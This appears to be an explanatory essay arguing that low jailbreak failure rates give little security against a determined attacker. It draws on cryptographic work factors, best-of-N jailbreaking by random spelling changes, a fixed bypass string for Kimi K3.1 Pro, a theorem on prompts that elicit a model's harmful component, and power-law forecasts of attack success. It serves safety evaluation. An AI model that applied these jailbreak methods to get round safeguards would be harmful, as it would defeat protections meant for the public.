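# Why rare harmful outputs are not rare for an attacker, and what it costs to find them

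## Chance failures, attackers and what cryptographers call negligible

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the conversation so far, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse requests such as writing phishing emails or explaining how to build a weapon. Some people try to get around the refusals. Most safety tests measure how often a refusal fails, whereas security engineers judge a lock or a cipher by how much work it takes to break.

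### Every prompt has its own failure probability

A language model draws each answer at random from a distribution of possible answers, some of which may be harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats this risk as a property of the prompt and defines it as the probability that a fixed judge counts one sampled answer as harmful. That probability varies a great deal. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the paper estimates it at about 2 in 10,000 for Qwen2.5-7B and slightly under one in a million for Phi-4.

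A test that takes one answer per prompt will nearly always miss probabilities of that size. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random draws per request, it had produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the same change raised the figure from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the answers. Over 10,000 draws, even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in several thousand will produce false hits, so the higher figures may be inflated. Still, many requests that a model usually refuses will sometimes get a harmful answer.

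Developers lower these probabilities in several ways. Safety training makes the model itself less likely to give harmful answers. A safeguard classifier is a separate model or probe that checks inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks exchanges that look harmful. The effects multiply. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 1,000 draws, and the classifier misses one in 100 of those answers, a harmful answer reaches the user once in 100,000 draws. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's conversation, further improved how its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests.

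Results on direct harmful requests now look very good. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, gave harmless answers to 99.78% of the clearly violating requests in Anthropic's own test. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the company's report, took this as a sign that the test could no longer show much improvement. But the test consists of harmful requests, which most people don't make. The natural failure rate is the share of outputs that are harmful when prompts come from ordinary use and nobody is searching for failures.

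OpenAI has measured rates of this sort. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats released with their users' consent. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. A sample that large can detect a rate as low as 0.001%, or one reply in 100,000. 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about eleven of the rate in the company's private traffic, which is imprecise but useful for events this rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the same procedure using the company's own past conversations. Sheahan and Carroll ran the full deployed system, so their rates describe the product rather than the bare model.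 A product has a separate natural failure rate for each of the 19 categories, which range from advice on violent crime to false claims of having finished a task.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safeguarded model give help that its developer wants it to refuse. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and it is automated when a program or another model does the searching. Because red-teamers do not draw their prompts from ordinary use, they can learn little from a natural failure rate. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that inputs that are very rare in one distribution can become much more common when an adversary chooses the distribution.

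Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack succeeds. It matters a lot which of the two is reported. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a well-known comparison in which one attack on the model Llama 2 scored 89% and an older one 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 sampled answers to each request, while the 31% came from a single answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 draws will contain at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. So the gap between the two scores may come more from how success was counted than from the newer attack being better.

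The judge can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge's errors lean towards false alarms on one system and misses on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

### A checksum and an authentication code

Communications engineers dealt with the difference between accidental and deliberate failure long before language models existed. A computer sending a message over a noisy line can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver recomputes the number and discards the message if the two disagree. CRC-32, a widely used checksum, is 32 bits long and so has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If noise thoroughly scrambles a message, the result will match its checksum by chance about once in 4.3 billion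 times, which is an excellent failure rate for accidental errors.

The designers of WEP, the encryption scheme of early Wi-Fi networks, used the CRC-32 checksum to detect tampering. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) showed why this failed. The checksum c is linear, meaning that c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y) for any two strings x and y, where ⊕ flips a bit of one string wherever the other has a 1. To flip a chosen set of bits, D, in a message M, an attacker computes c(D) and flips those bits in the attached checksum, which becomes c(M) ⊕ c(D). By linearity that equals c(M ⊕ D), the correct checksum of the altered message, so the receiver accepts it. WEP encrypted a message by combining it with a stream of key-dependent bits using the same ⊕ operation, so the attack also worked on encrypted messages, and the attacker needed neither the key nor the contents of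 M.

The check failed once in 4.3 billion times against noise but every time against this attack, which required computing only one more checksum. A longer checksum of the same kind would also have been linear, so it wouldn't have stopped the attack either. Some manufacturers sold WEP equipment with 104-bit keys instead of the standard 40-bit ones, which made the key too hard to guess, but this didn't help because the attack didn't involve the key.

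As a remedy, Borisov and colleagues recommended a message authentication code, a check value that depends on a secret key shared by sender and receiver. Someone who alters the message cannot compute the new value without the key and, if the code is sound, can do little better than guess. A guess at a 128-bit value succeeds with probability 2^−128. An authentication code cut down to 32 bits would miss random corruption about as often as CRC-32 does, so the two differ in practice only when someone alters the message deliberately.

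### Work, efficient attackers and negligible chances

Cryptographers call the effort an attacker needs to break a system its work factor, and measure it in operations, queries, hours or money. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues complain in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that tests of language models seldom report a comparable measure. They compare a model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt with one that complies only on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, both have an attack success rate of 100%, though the second took ten times the effort.

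Work factors in cryptography are enormous, so people quote them as logarithms. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system as having a *security strength* of S bits if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. One of its current standards allows strengths of 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits, and NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient. *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, a textbook chapter by Rosulek, gives 2018 cloud-computing prices for work on this scale. Running 2^50 processor cycles cost about $3.50, 2^65 about $130,000 and 2^75 about $130 million. Running 2^92 cost $20 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the United States, and the price of 2^128 is too large to compare with any real sum of money. A system's security strength is based on the best known attack, so the discovery of a better one can lower it even if the system hasn't changed.

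A cipher's designer chooses such a number by setting the security parameter, usually the length of the key. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017) likens it to a dial. Turning it up makes keys longer and encryption slower, but it increases the attacker's work far more than the defender's. Going from a 64-bit to a 128-bit key doubles the key's length and multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^64, about 18 billion billion. Lengthening WEP's key did not raise the attacker's work in this way, at least for tampering.

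An attacker with unlimited guesses can find any key, so cryptographers promise security only against efficient attackers. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as a possible upper limit for a determined and wealthy adversary. At the speed of the machine in Rosulek's price list, that is about 2^73 cycles, and running 2^128 cycles would take some 36 million billion times as long. The formal definition sets no fixed limit. An attacker is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the security parameter k, such as k^3 or k^10, as k grows. A brute-force search through 2^k keys is not efficient, because 2^k eventually outgrows every polynomial.

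The definition limits the attacker's running time and also requires that the chance of success be negligible, because an attacker who makes one blind guess at a key is very fast and has some chance of being right. A function f(k) is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/k^c once k is large enough. The chance of guessing a k-bit key, 2^−k, meets this condition. The function 1/k^100 does not, although at k = 128 it is already as small as 2^−700. The word describes how a probability shrinks as the defender increases k, and Boneh and Shoup warn that the formal definitions model the everyday idea only very crudely. Engineers choose actual key lengths by bits of security.

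The definition is this demanding because attackers can try again. Suppose one attempt succeeds with negligible probability f(k) and the attacker makes k^d attempts, for some constant d. The chance that at least one succeeds is at most the sum of the separate chances, k^d × f(k). Since f is negligible, for any c, f(k) is below 1/k^(c+d) for all large enough k, and the product is then below 1/k^c. The total chance therefore stays negligible for any polynomial number of attempts. With k = 128, making k^3 guesses (about two million) at a key raises the chance of success from 2^−128 to 2^−107. But if a single attempt succeeded with probability 1/k^5, k^6 attempts would bring k successes on average.

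A failure rate that stays at one in a million whatever the defender does is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because no constant rate above zero is, however small.

The promise also has to cover every efficient attacker. Rosulek calculates that one obvious guessing strategy has a tiny chance of success, then points out that a cleverer program might do better. Attackers may also know how the system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". The rule is practical because designs leak, people take products apart, and replacing a stolen key is much quicker than replacing a design that thousands of machines share. For a language model, the rule means assuming that attackers know which classifiers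 the developer uses and how it trained the model to refuse.

### One in a million, in bits

Suppose that each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds with probability one in a million, independently of the others. Angell and colleagues estimated a rate close to this for Phi-4 on the xenophobia request. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^N, which reaches one half at N ≈ 693,000. The base-2 logarithm of 693,000 is about 19.4, so a failure rate that seems safe provides only about 19 bits of security, while standard ciphers are designed to provide 128. To reach 128 bits through rarity alone, the chance per attempt would have to be about 2 in 10^39.

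An attempt on a language model takes much more computation than one step of a code-breaking program. By the rule of thumb that Ehghaghi and colleagues use, a model with 8 billion parameters does about 4 trillion arithmetic operations to write a 250-token answer, which adds 42 bits. The total of roughly 61 bits is still far short of the 80 that NIST no longer accepts as secure. An attacker who uses a company's service pays the company's price instead of running those operations, and what attacks cost in practice has to be measured.

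The same arithmetic applies to ordinary traffic, without an attacker. Angell and colleagues note that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens daily on average. At a billion queries a day, it would happen a thousand times a day. But these failures reach random users, most of whom have no use for them, whereas an attacker wants one particular answer and keeps querying until it comes.

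The figure of 693,000 attempts also assumes that the attacker keeps making the same kind of attempt and learns nothing from the results. Requests differ in difficulty, which changes how the chance of success grows with the number of tries. A competent attacker also looks for a method with better odds, as the WEP attackers did when they computed a checksum instead of waiting for one to match by chance. Whether a small failure rate protects anyone therefore depends on how far attackers can raise it and how much effort that takes. It also depends on whether developers have a setting like key length that they could increase, with acceptable drawbacks, until the search became infeasible.

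## Why a failure rate on ordinary prompts does not bound an attacker

In November 2026, FAR.AI, an organisation that stress-tests AI systems, published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), which tested a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers added one short, fixed piece of text, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, also describes a fixed string that attackers can reuse across many requests.

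Every request in the test was harmful, so neither Kimi figure measures how often the model fails in ordinary use. The share of harmful answers in ordinary use is probably well below 0.3%. An even lower share would have been no better for predicting what the added text could do.

### An average and a maximum

A model answers prompt x harmfully with probability q(x), and x turns up in ordinary use with probability D(x). The natural failure rate F is the average of q(x) weighted by D(x), which is the sum of D(x) × q(x) over all prompts.

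An attacker has no reason to draw prompts from D. *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's problem as choosing, from a set of allowed prompts, the one that maximises the expected harm of the most harmful of n sampled answers. If the attacker samples one answer and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, the maximum expected harm is the largest q(x) in the set. The set may be limited to prompts that begin with a given request and continue with text the attacker chooses, but most attacks do not restrict it.

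F does put some limit on q(x). No term in the sum is negative, so D(x) × q(x) can't exceed F, and q(x) is at most F / D(x). If the natural failure rate F is one in a million, a prompt that makes up a thousandth of all traffic can fail at most one time in a thousand on average. But if a prompt is rarer than one in a million, F / D(x) is above 1 and doesn't constrain q(x) at all. Most prompts longer than a few words are that rare.

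A string of 20 tokens, each with about a one-in-a-thousand chance (10 bits) of following the tokens before it, has a natural probability of about 2^−200, or 6 in 10^61. Even if the string produced a harmful answer every time, it would add only that much to the natural failure rate. At a billion prompts a day, the expected wait for someone to type it by accident is about 4 × 10^48 years, but an attacker who knows the string can type it immediately.

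There could also be an enormous number of such strings. If 2^180 of them always broke the model, together they would produce a natural failure rate of about one in a million. Nobody knows how many exist for any real model, but a low F doesn't rule out a great many.

A probability of 2^−200 does not amount to 200 bits of security. A 200-bit key is hard to guess because only one key works and a wrong guess doesn't help find it. Jailbreak strings needn't have either property, since many may work and an attacker can use the model's responses to steer the search. The work factor is therefore the effort needed to find one working string, which could range from none, if somebody has posted it online, to more than any attacker could manage. F is the wrong evidence for judging that effort, whether it is small or large. Beyer and colleagues note that nobody can solve their maximisation exactly because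 there are far too many possible prompts, so practical attacks improve a prompt step by step instead. A prompt with a high q(x) may exist without anyone being able to find it.

### Composite numbers that pass as prime

Cryptographers had the same problem when testing whether numbers are prime. Many encryption systems need large primes, and programs usually check them with the Miller-Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, with d odd, and picks a random number a, called the base. The number passes if a^d leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, or if any of the e terms a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on leaves remainder n − 1. A prime always passes. A composite number (one with smaller factors) other than 9 passes for at most a quarter of bases, so t rounds with independent random bases let any given composite through with probability at most (1/4)^t.

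*From Worst to Average Case to Incremental Search Bounds* (2024) gives the standard terms for errors in primality testing. The worst-case error probability is the highest chance that any composite passes the test, while the average-case error probability is the chance that a randomly drawn number is composite given that it passes. If a random 2048-bit number passes three rounds, a known bound puts the chance that it is composite below 2^−134. But an attacker can construct a composite that passes the same three rounds with probability 1/64.

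OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, chose how many rounds of its primality test to run based on the test's average performance on random numbers. Larger random composites are easier to catch, so it ran fewer rounds on larger numbers and advertised an error rate below 2^−80. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) constructed 2048-bit composites that the library declared prime with probability 1/16, the highest possible error rate for two rounds. An attacker who can keep submitting such numbers needs 16 attempts on average to get one accepted.

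The advertised rate was correct for numbers that the library generated itself. Average-case estimates are useful for such numbers, and *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (Einsele and Paterson, 2023) gives the first ones for another popular primality test. But some programs accept primes from a server, and a malicious supplier who sends a composite instead may be able to eavesdrop on the connection. This didn't work against OpenSSL's own key exchange, which imposed further conditions on the numbers, but Albrecht and colleagues got malicious parameters past two other libraries, Bouncy Castle and Botan.

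Running more rounds is a simple fix because any composite above 9, even one built by an attacker, has at most a one-quarter chance of passing each round. Forty rounds bring the error back to at most 2^−80, but the bases must be unpredictable. GNU GMP, another library, started its random number generator from the same state each time, so an attacker could work out the bases in advance. Albrecht and colleagues built a 1024-bit composite that always passed up to 15 rounds. Several other libraries drew their bases from a fixed list of primes, which let the researchers construct composites that passed any number of rounds.

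Nobody has proved a ceiling on q(x) that holds for every prompt x to a large language model, comparable to the one-quarter limit. Without one, developers can't calculate how many extra checks would make up for an attacker's freedom to choose the input.

### How a short prompt can outweigh tiny odds

Language models learn from many kinds of text, some of it harmful. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as a mixture of two sources of text, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is badly behaved and P₊ is well behaved. In this description, each text comes entirely from one source, and the prior weight α is the probability that it comes from P₋ when there is no prompt. Safety training makes α small.

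A prompt is evidence about which source is producing the text, so it shifts the odds between them. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the harmful source after a prompt s are the prior odds, α/(1 − α), multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s), the probability of s under the harmful source divided by its probability under the safe one. If a prompt is much more typical of harmful text than of safe text, the harmful source gains weight and the model becomes more likely to continue with harmful text.

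Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem by adding assumptions. They suppose that every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The harmful source must have a weight α above zero, and its average score must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. The sources must also remain distinguishable: however many sentences the harmful source has already written, its next one must favour P₋ over P₊ by more than some fixed amount β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities. Then, for any small ε, there is a prompt of

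(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prior weight enters only through its logarithm.

Suppose that α is one in a billion and each sentence is four times as probable under the harmful source, so it gives 2 bits of evidence for that source. A billion is about 2^30, so the attacker needs about 30 bits, or 15 sentences, to make the odds roughly even. The odds of the harmful source are about one in a million after five sentences, one in a thousand after ten, and 1,100 to one in its favour after 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 18 sentences.

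Making the harmful source rarer helps a defender far less than lengthening a cipher key does. Halving α adds only half a sentence to the attacker's prompt, so making the source a million times rarer adds only ten sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer adds a protective system prompt, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to that prompt's length. If the developer generates n answers and shows only the best behaved, the length of text the attacker needs grows with log n. In the example, the attacker would need about five more sentences if the developer generated 1,000 answers for every one shown. An attack spread over a conversation takes more text than a single prompt, because the model's early refusals stay in the conversation and count as evidence for the safe source.

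In the Kimi result, the increase from 0.3% to 99.4% changes the odds from about 332 to 1 against to 166 to 1 in favour. That is a factor of roughly 55,000, or about 16 bits, which would take eight sentences at 2 bits a sentence. The comparison is loose because the percentages are shares of requests, not the odds for any one request.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from 2023. They had no way to extract its harmful component, so they trained a copy to make disagreeable statements as a stand-in. When they fed the copy's sentences to the original, it became disagreeable too after about three of them. The default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Across the models and behaviours they tried, they estimated α at between about one in 70 million and one in 10 trillion. Each sentence contributed between 7 and 29 bits, well above the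 2 bits in the example.

Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in the version of the model without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer, which lowers α, but also easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompts that the theorem guarantees. These numbers may not carry over from disagreeable opinions to accurate instructions for a weapon.

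### Where the assumptions may fail

The mixture formula alone assumes very little, because anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts on paper. The stronger assumptions concern the properties that the parts must have, and the fixed β looks the most doubtful of these. It requires the hundredth harmful sentence to be about as informative as the first. Suppose instead that the k-th sentence supplies 2/k bits, so that the first supplies 2 bits and the second supplies 1. Fifteen sentences then supply fewer than 7 bits, and reaching 30 bits takes about 1.8 million sentences. If each sentence supplies half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 4 bits and no prompt of this kind works. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a shrinking β would change how the prompt's length depends on α.

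A later paper, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), allows for some of this. It studies prompts that contain worked examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues also assume a safe and a harmful mode, with each harmful example adding to the log-odds of the harmful mode and each benign one subtracting from them. But they also subtract a penalty for every pair of harmful examples that resemble each other. If the formula is taken literally, this penalty can prevent the attack from succeeding. If each example adds 2 bits and the penalty is 0.1 bits per pair, the total peaks at 21 bits with about 20 examples and never reaches the 30 bits needed. If the penalty is 0.05 bits per pair, 20 examples are just enough. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues expect varied examples to work better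 than repetitive ones.

They say that earlier theories of this type had not been directly validated on realistic models, and they looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. They recorded its internal activity under prompts with different mixes of examples and tested how many clusters best described the recordings. Two clusters fitted better than one, three or four by a standard criterion that penalises extra complexity. This gives the two-mode picture some support, but less than it may seem to, because the researchers chose the mixes themselves, and recordings made under contrasting conditions could well form two clusters whether or not a fixed harmful mode exists. The number of clusters also doesn't show that evidence adds up in the way the formula requires.

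Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) provide better support for the accumulation itself in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. In controlled experiments, they trained models to suppress a behaviour and then tried to bring it back with examples in the prompt. They also tested existing chat models. Formulas based on Bayes' rule accurately predicted when the suppressed behaviour would return. This result covers prompts made of many examples, and the formulas may not work for other kinds of jailbreak. *Blink of an eye* (2025) proposes a more general account in which a jailbreak occurs when an unaligned component gives the current text a much higher probability than the aligned one does. Its experiment, too, used two separate models, one jailbroken and one not, to stand in for the components.

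Another objection is that Wolf and colleagues score harm in single sentences, whereas a useful answer to a dangerous request may run to several pages and has to be correct. They suggest scoring paragraphs instead, which would change the values of α and β. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) criticise the single-sentence model in *Mission Impossible* and work with longer pieces of text from the start.

Su and colleagues also give a reason to expect a harmful component. They prove a bound on how far a model's answers to harmful prompts can differ from those in its training text. The bound is the model's average error in training, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows, all divided by the share of harmful prompts in the training text. A model that has learned its training text well should therefore be able to imitate the harmful parts too. But if harmful prompts make up 1% of the text,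 the bound is 100 times looser than the average error, and if the developer filters nearly all of them out, it is too loose to guarantee anything. Even then, the usual method of computing token probabilities gives every harmful sentence a probability above zero. But the theorem by Wolf and colleagues requires a much stronger condition, a coherent source that keeps producing harmful text.

The theorem also applies only to the model, not to any safeguards around it. Its prompts consist of sentences sampled from the harmful source, and a classifier that screens user input might well flag 15 of those in a row. An attacker would then need text that shifts the model's odds without being flagged, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such text exists.

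### Errors close to every noisy image

Researchers studying image classifiers found a geometric version of this argument before chatbots became common. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether errors so close to the original image should be surprising, given how often classifiers fail on images with random noise added.

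An image with n colour values can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value, the classifier mislabels the result with some probability μ. The points it mislabels form the error set. When μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all noisy images lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of the error set, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. The factor −Φ⁻¹(μ) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 10^−6, the distance is about 4.75σ.

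Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of an image's n values has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 387σ for an image with 150,000 values. If one noisy image in a million is misclassified, a typical noisy image has an error within 4.75σ, or about 1.2% of the length of the noise. An attacker can reach that error with such a small change by putting all of it into the direction that matters, whereas random noise is spread over 150,000 directions, almost all of them irrelevant to the classifier's decision.

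Lowering the error rate helps the defender little. At an error rate of one in a trillion, the distance grows from 4.75σ to about 7σ. Even at 2^−128, the chance of guessing a standard cipher key, it would be only about 13σ, or 3.4% of the length of the noise. The bound requires no assumptions about the classifier, and the distance is greatest when the error set is everything on the far side of a flat boundary.

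Ford and colleagues compared the bound with measurements on five classifiers, using a gradient-based search to find nearby errors. All five came close to the bound, meaning that their errors lay about as far away as the error rates allowed. Ford and colleagues also measured distances from clean images to the nearest errors they could find, which the bound doesn't cover but a flat-boundary model predicts. Adding noise of typical length 31.4 to a photograph of a panda made one classifier mistake it for a miniature poodle once in 1,000 times. The flat-boundary model predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away from the clean photograph, and the search found one 0.189 away. For another image and classifier, the nearest error found was about twice as far away as predicted.

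This has limits even for images, because the inequality is about Gaussian noise and photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial dataset for which the only way to make adversarial examples rarer was to reduce the ordinary error rate. They doubted that the relationship was so simple for real images, since other researchers had made classifiers harder to attack without reducing their ordinary errors. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs may have adversarial examples. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes results in which they follow from the geometry of the problem alone.

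The argument doesn't carry over directly to text. A prompt is a sequence of separate symbols, so there is no Gaussian noise to add. Similar inequalities exist for sequences, with distance measured as the number of symbols changed. If prompts were 1,000 independently chosen tokens and one in a million caused a failure, a prompt would be, on average, at most about 83 token changes from one that fails. But the tokens in a real prompt depend heavily on each other, so the independence assumption doesn't hold, and changing 83 of them could easily destroy the request.

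An attacker on a language model also wants a particular answer, but the nearest failure may be an unrelated offensive remark. Similarly, Ford and colleagues found an error at a distance of 0.024 from the panda photograph when any wrong label would do, about eight times closer than the poodle error.

A jailbreak doesn't have to be a small change. Makers of adversarial images usually keep their changes too small for a person to notice, but Su and colleagues point out that any change to a prompt is noticeable, so there is no natural limit on its size. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is the information requested, and a query, which is the wording around it, and allow the attacker to change only the query. They then apply a geometric argument to the model's answers instead of its inputs. For a given harmful concept, a model's probabilities for all possible answers form a point in a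 high-dimensional space, and the proof limits the volume of the region in which no jailbreak exists. Under their assumptions, jailbreaks remain possible after safety training. They assume, among other things, that the training leaves harmful answers among the possible outputs. The proof doesn't address how much work it takes to find a jailbreak.

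## Repeated attempts and how success grows with their number

The simplest way to look for a jailbreak is to keep trying. As in the one-in-a-million example, if each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01, that is 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 400. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the first two figures as an illustration and warn that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt or sets of requests of varying difficulty.

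### Requests of unequal difficulty

When an attack success rate covers many requests with different values of p, the share still unbroken after N attempts at each is the average of (1 − p)^N across all the requests. The average p alone isn't enough to calculate this share.

Two sets of requests can have the same average p but differ in how many an attacker breaks with repeated attempts. Suppose the average is 0.001 in both sets. In the first, every request has p = 0.001. In the second, 1% of the requests have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0. One attempt per request breaks 0.1% of either set on average, so the average result doesn't distinguish them. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker has broken about 63% of the first set and 1% of the second.

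Variation in p always slows the attacker down in this sense. The chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, curves upwards as a function of p for any N above 1, so its average over unequal values of p is higher than its value at their mean. But an attacker who wants one of the vulnerable answers gets it sooner in the uneven set, after ten attempts on average, compared with 1,000 in the even set. That number depends only on the p of the request in question, which can't be read from the attack success rate for the whole set.

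### Ten thousand altered requests

The best-known measurements of this kind come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, up to 10,000 times, with different random changes to the spelling and capitalisation each time. A model picked out answers that looked harmful, and they checked those by hand, counting an answer as a success even if it was incomplete.

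When Hughes and colleagues put each of 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once in plain wording, it answered one (0.6%). With 10,000 altered attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 78% of the requests for that model and 89% for GPT-4o. They estimated that a run on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request cost $9, including the judge, and that run succeeded on about half the requests.

On the strongest model from each of three companies, 500 randomly altered attempts got harmful answers to at least 3.5 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the plain wording. But when an altered text prompt that had succeeded was sent again, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. The relevant p for a best-of-N attack is therefore an average over both the random changes to the prompt and the model's random answers.

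This average varies between requests. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took. The rankings were similar for most pairs of models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Some requests are hard to break on nearly every model.

They found that a simple formula described the results well:

−log(ASR) = a × N^−b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate was 41% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 78% after 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.89, 0.47 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves the quantity on the left, and b is about 0.28. If that continued, breaking 95% of the requests would take about 3 million attempts at each one, and breaking 99% would take about a billion.

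Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts over a shorter range. They fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000, or after 7,200 for attacks that used images or sound. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

### How exponential curves average to a power law

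A formula in which a quantity shrinks as a fixed power of N is called a power law. A power law is surprising here because, for any one request, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how averaging over requests turns these exponential curves into a power law.

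For small p, the chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, is close to e^(−Np). This chance is nearly 1 if p is far below 1/N and nearly 0 if p is far above it. So the requests still unbroken after N attempts are roughly those with p below 1/N, and the shape of the curve depends on how many requests have a p that small.

Suppose that near p = 0 the density of requests is c × p^(b−1), for some constants c and b. For large N, the unbroken share is then

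∫ e^(−Np) × c × p^(b−1) dp = c × Γ(b) × N^−b

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. This is a power law. It matches the formula of Hughes and colleagues when nearly all requests are broken, because −log(1 − x) is close to x for small x. At lower success rates the two formulas differ somewhat.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unbroken share is exactly 1/(N + 1). With b = 0.3, half as many requests have p below 1 in 1,000 as below 1 in 100, and the number halves again for p below 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore halves the unbroken share. A thousand attempts break almost none of the requests with p near 1 in a million, so these keep the unbroken share up long after the easy requests have been broken.

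Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1). They then reanalyzed the data from the best-of-N experiments. The curve for each request fell exponentially, and for most models the values of p were concentrated near zero, as the theory predicts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, on which the success rate had risen faster than a power law would. The attack had broken every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average.

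The theorem doesn't explain why p should cluster near zero in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to be interested in results that form a neat curve. If the first suggestion is right, b depends on the test requests as well as the model, so a developer could get a different exponent by testing the same model on other requests.

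### Three forecasts for larger budgets

Testing every request 10,000 times is expensive, so it would be useful to predict the result from 100 attempts. Using each request's observed success rate as the estimate of p in the formula fails for hard requests. If none of the 100 attempts succeeds, the estimate of p is zero, and the forecast is that no attempt will ever succeed.

A better method is to estimate the distribution of p across all requests, including values too small to measure directly. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that p follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density near zero behaves like p^(α−1). The unbroken share then falls as a power law with exponent α. To forecast the share after N attempts, they measure it after n attempts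 and multiply by (n/N)^α.

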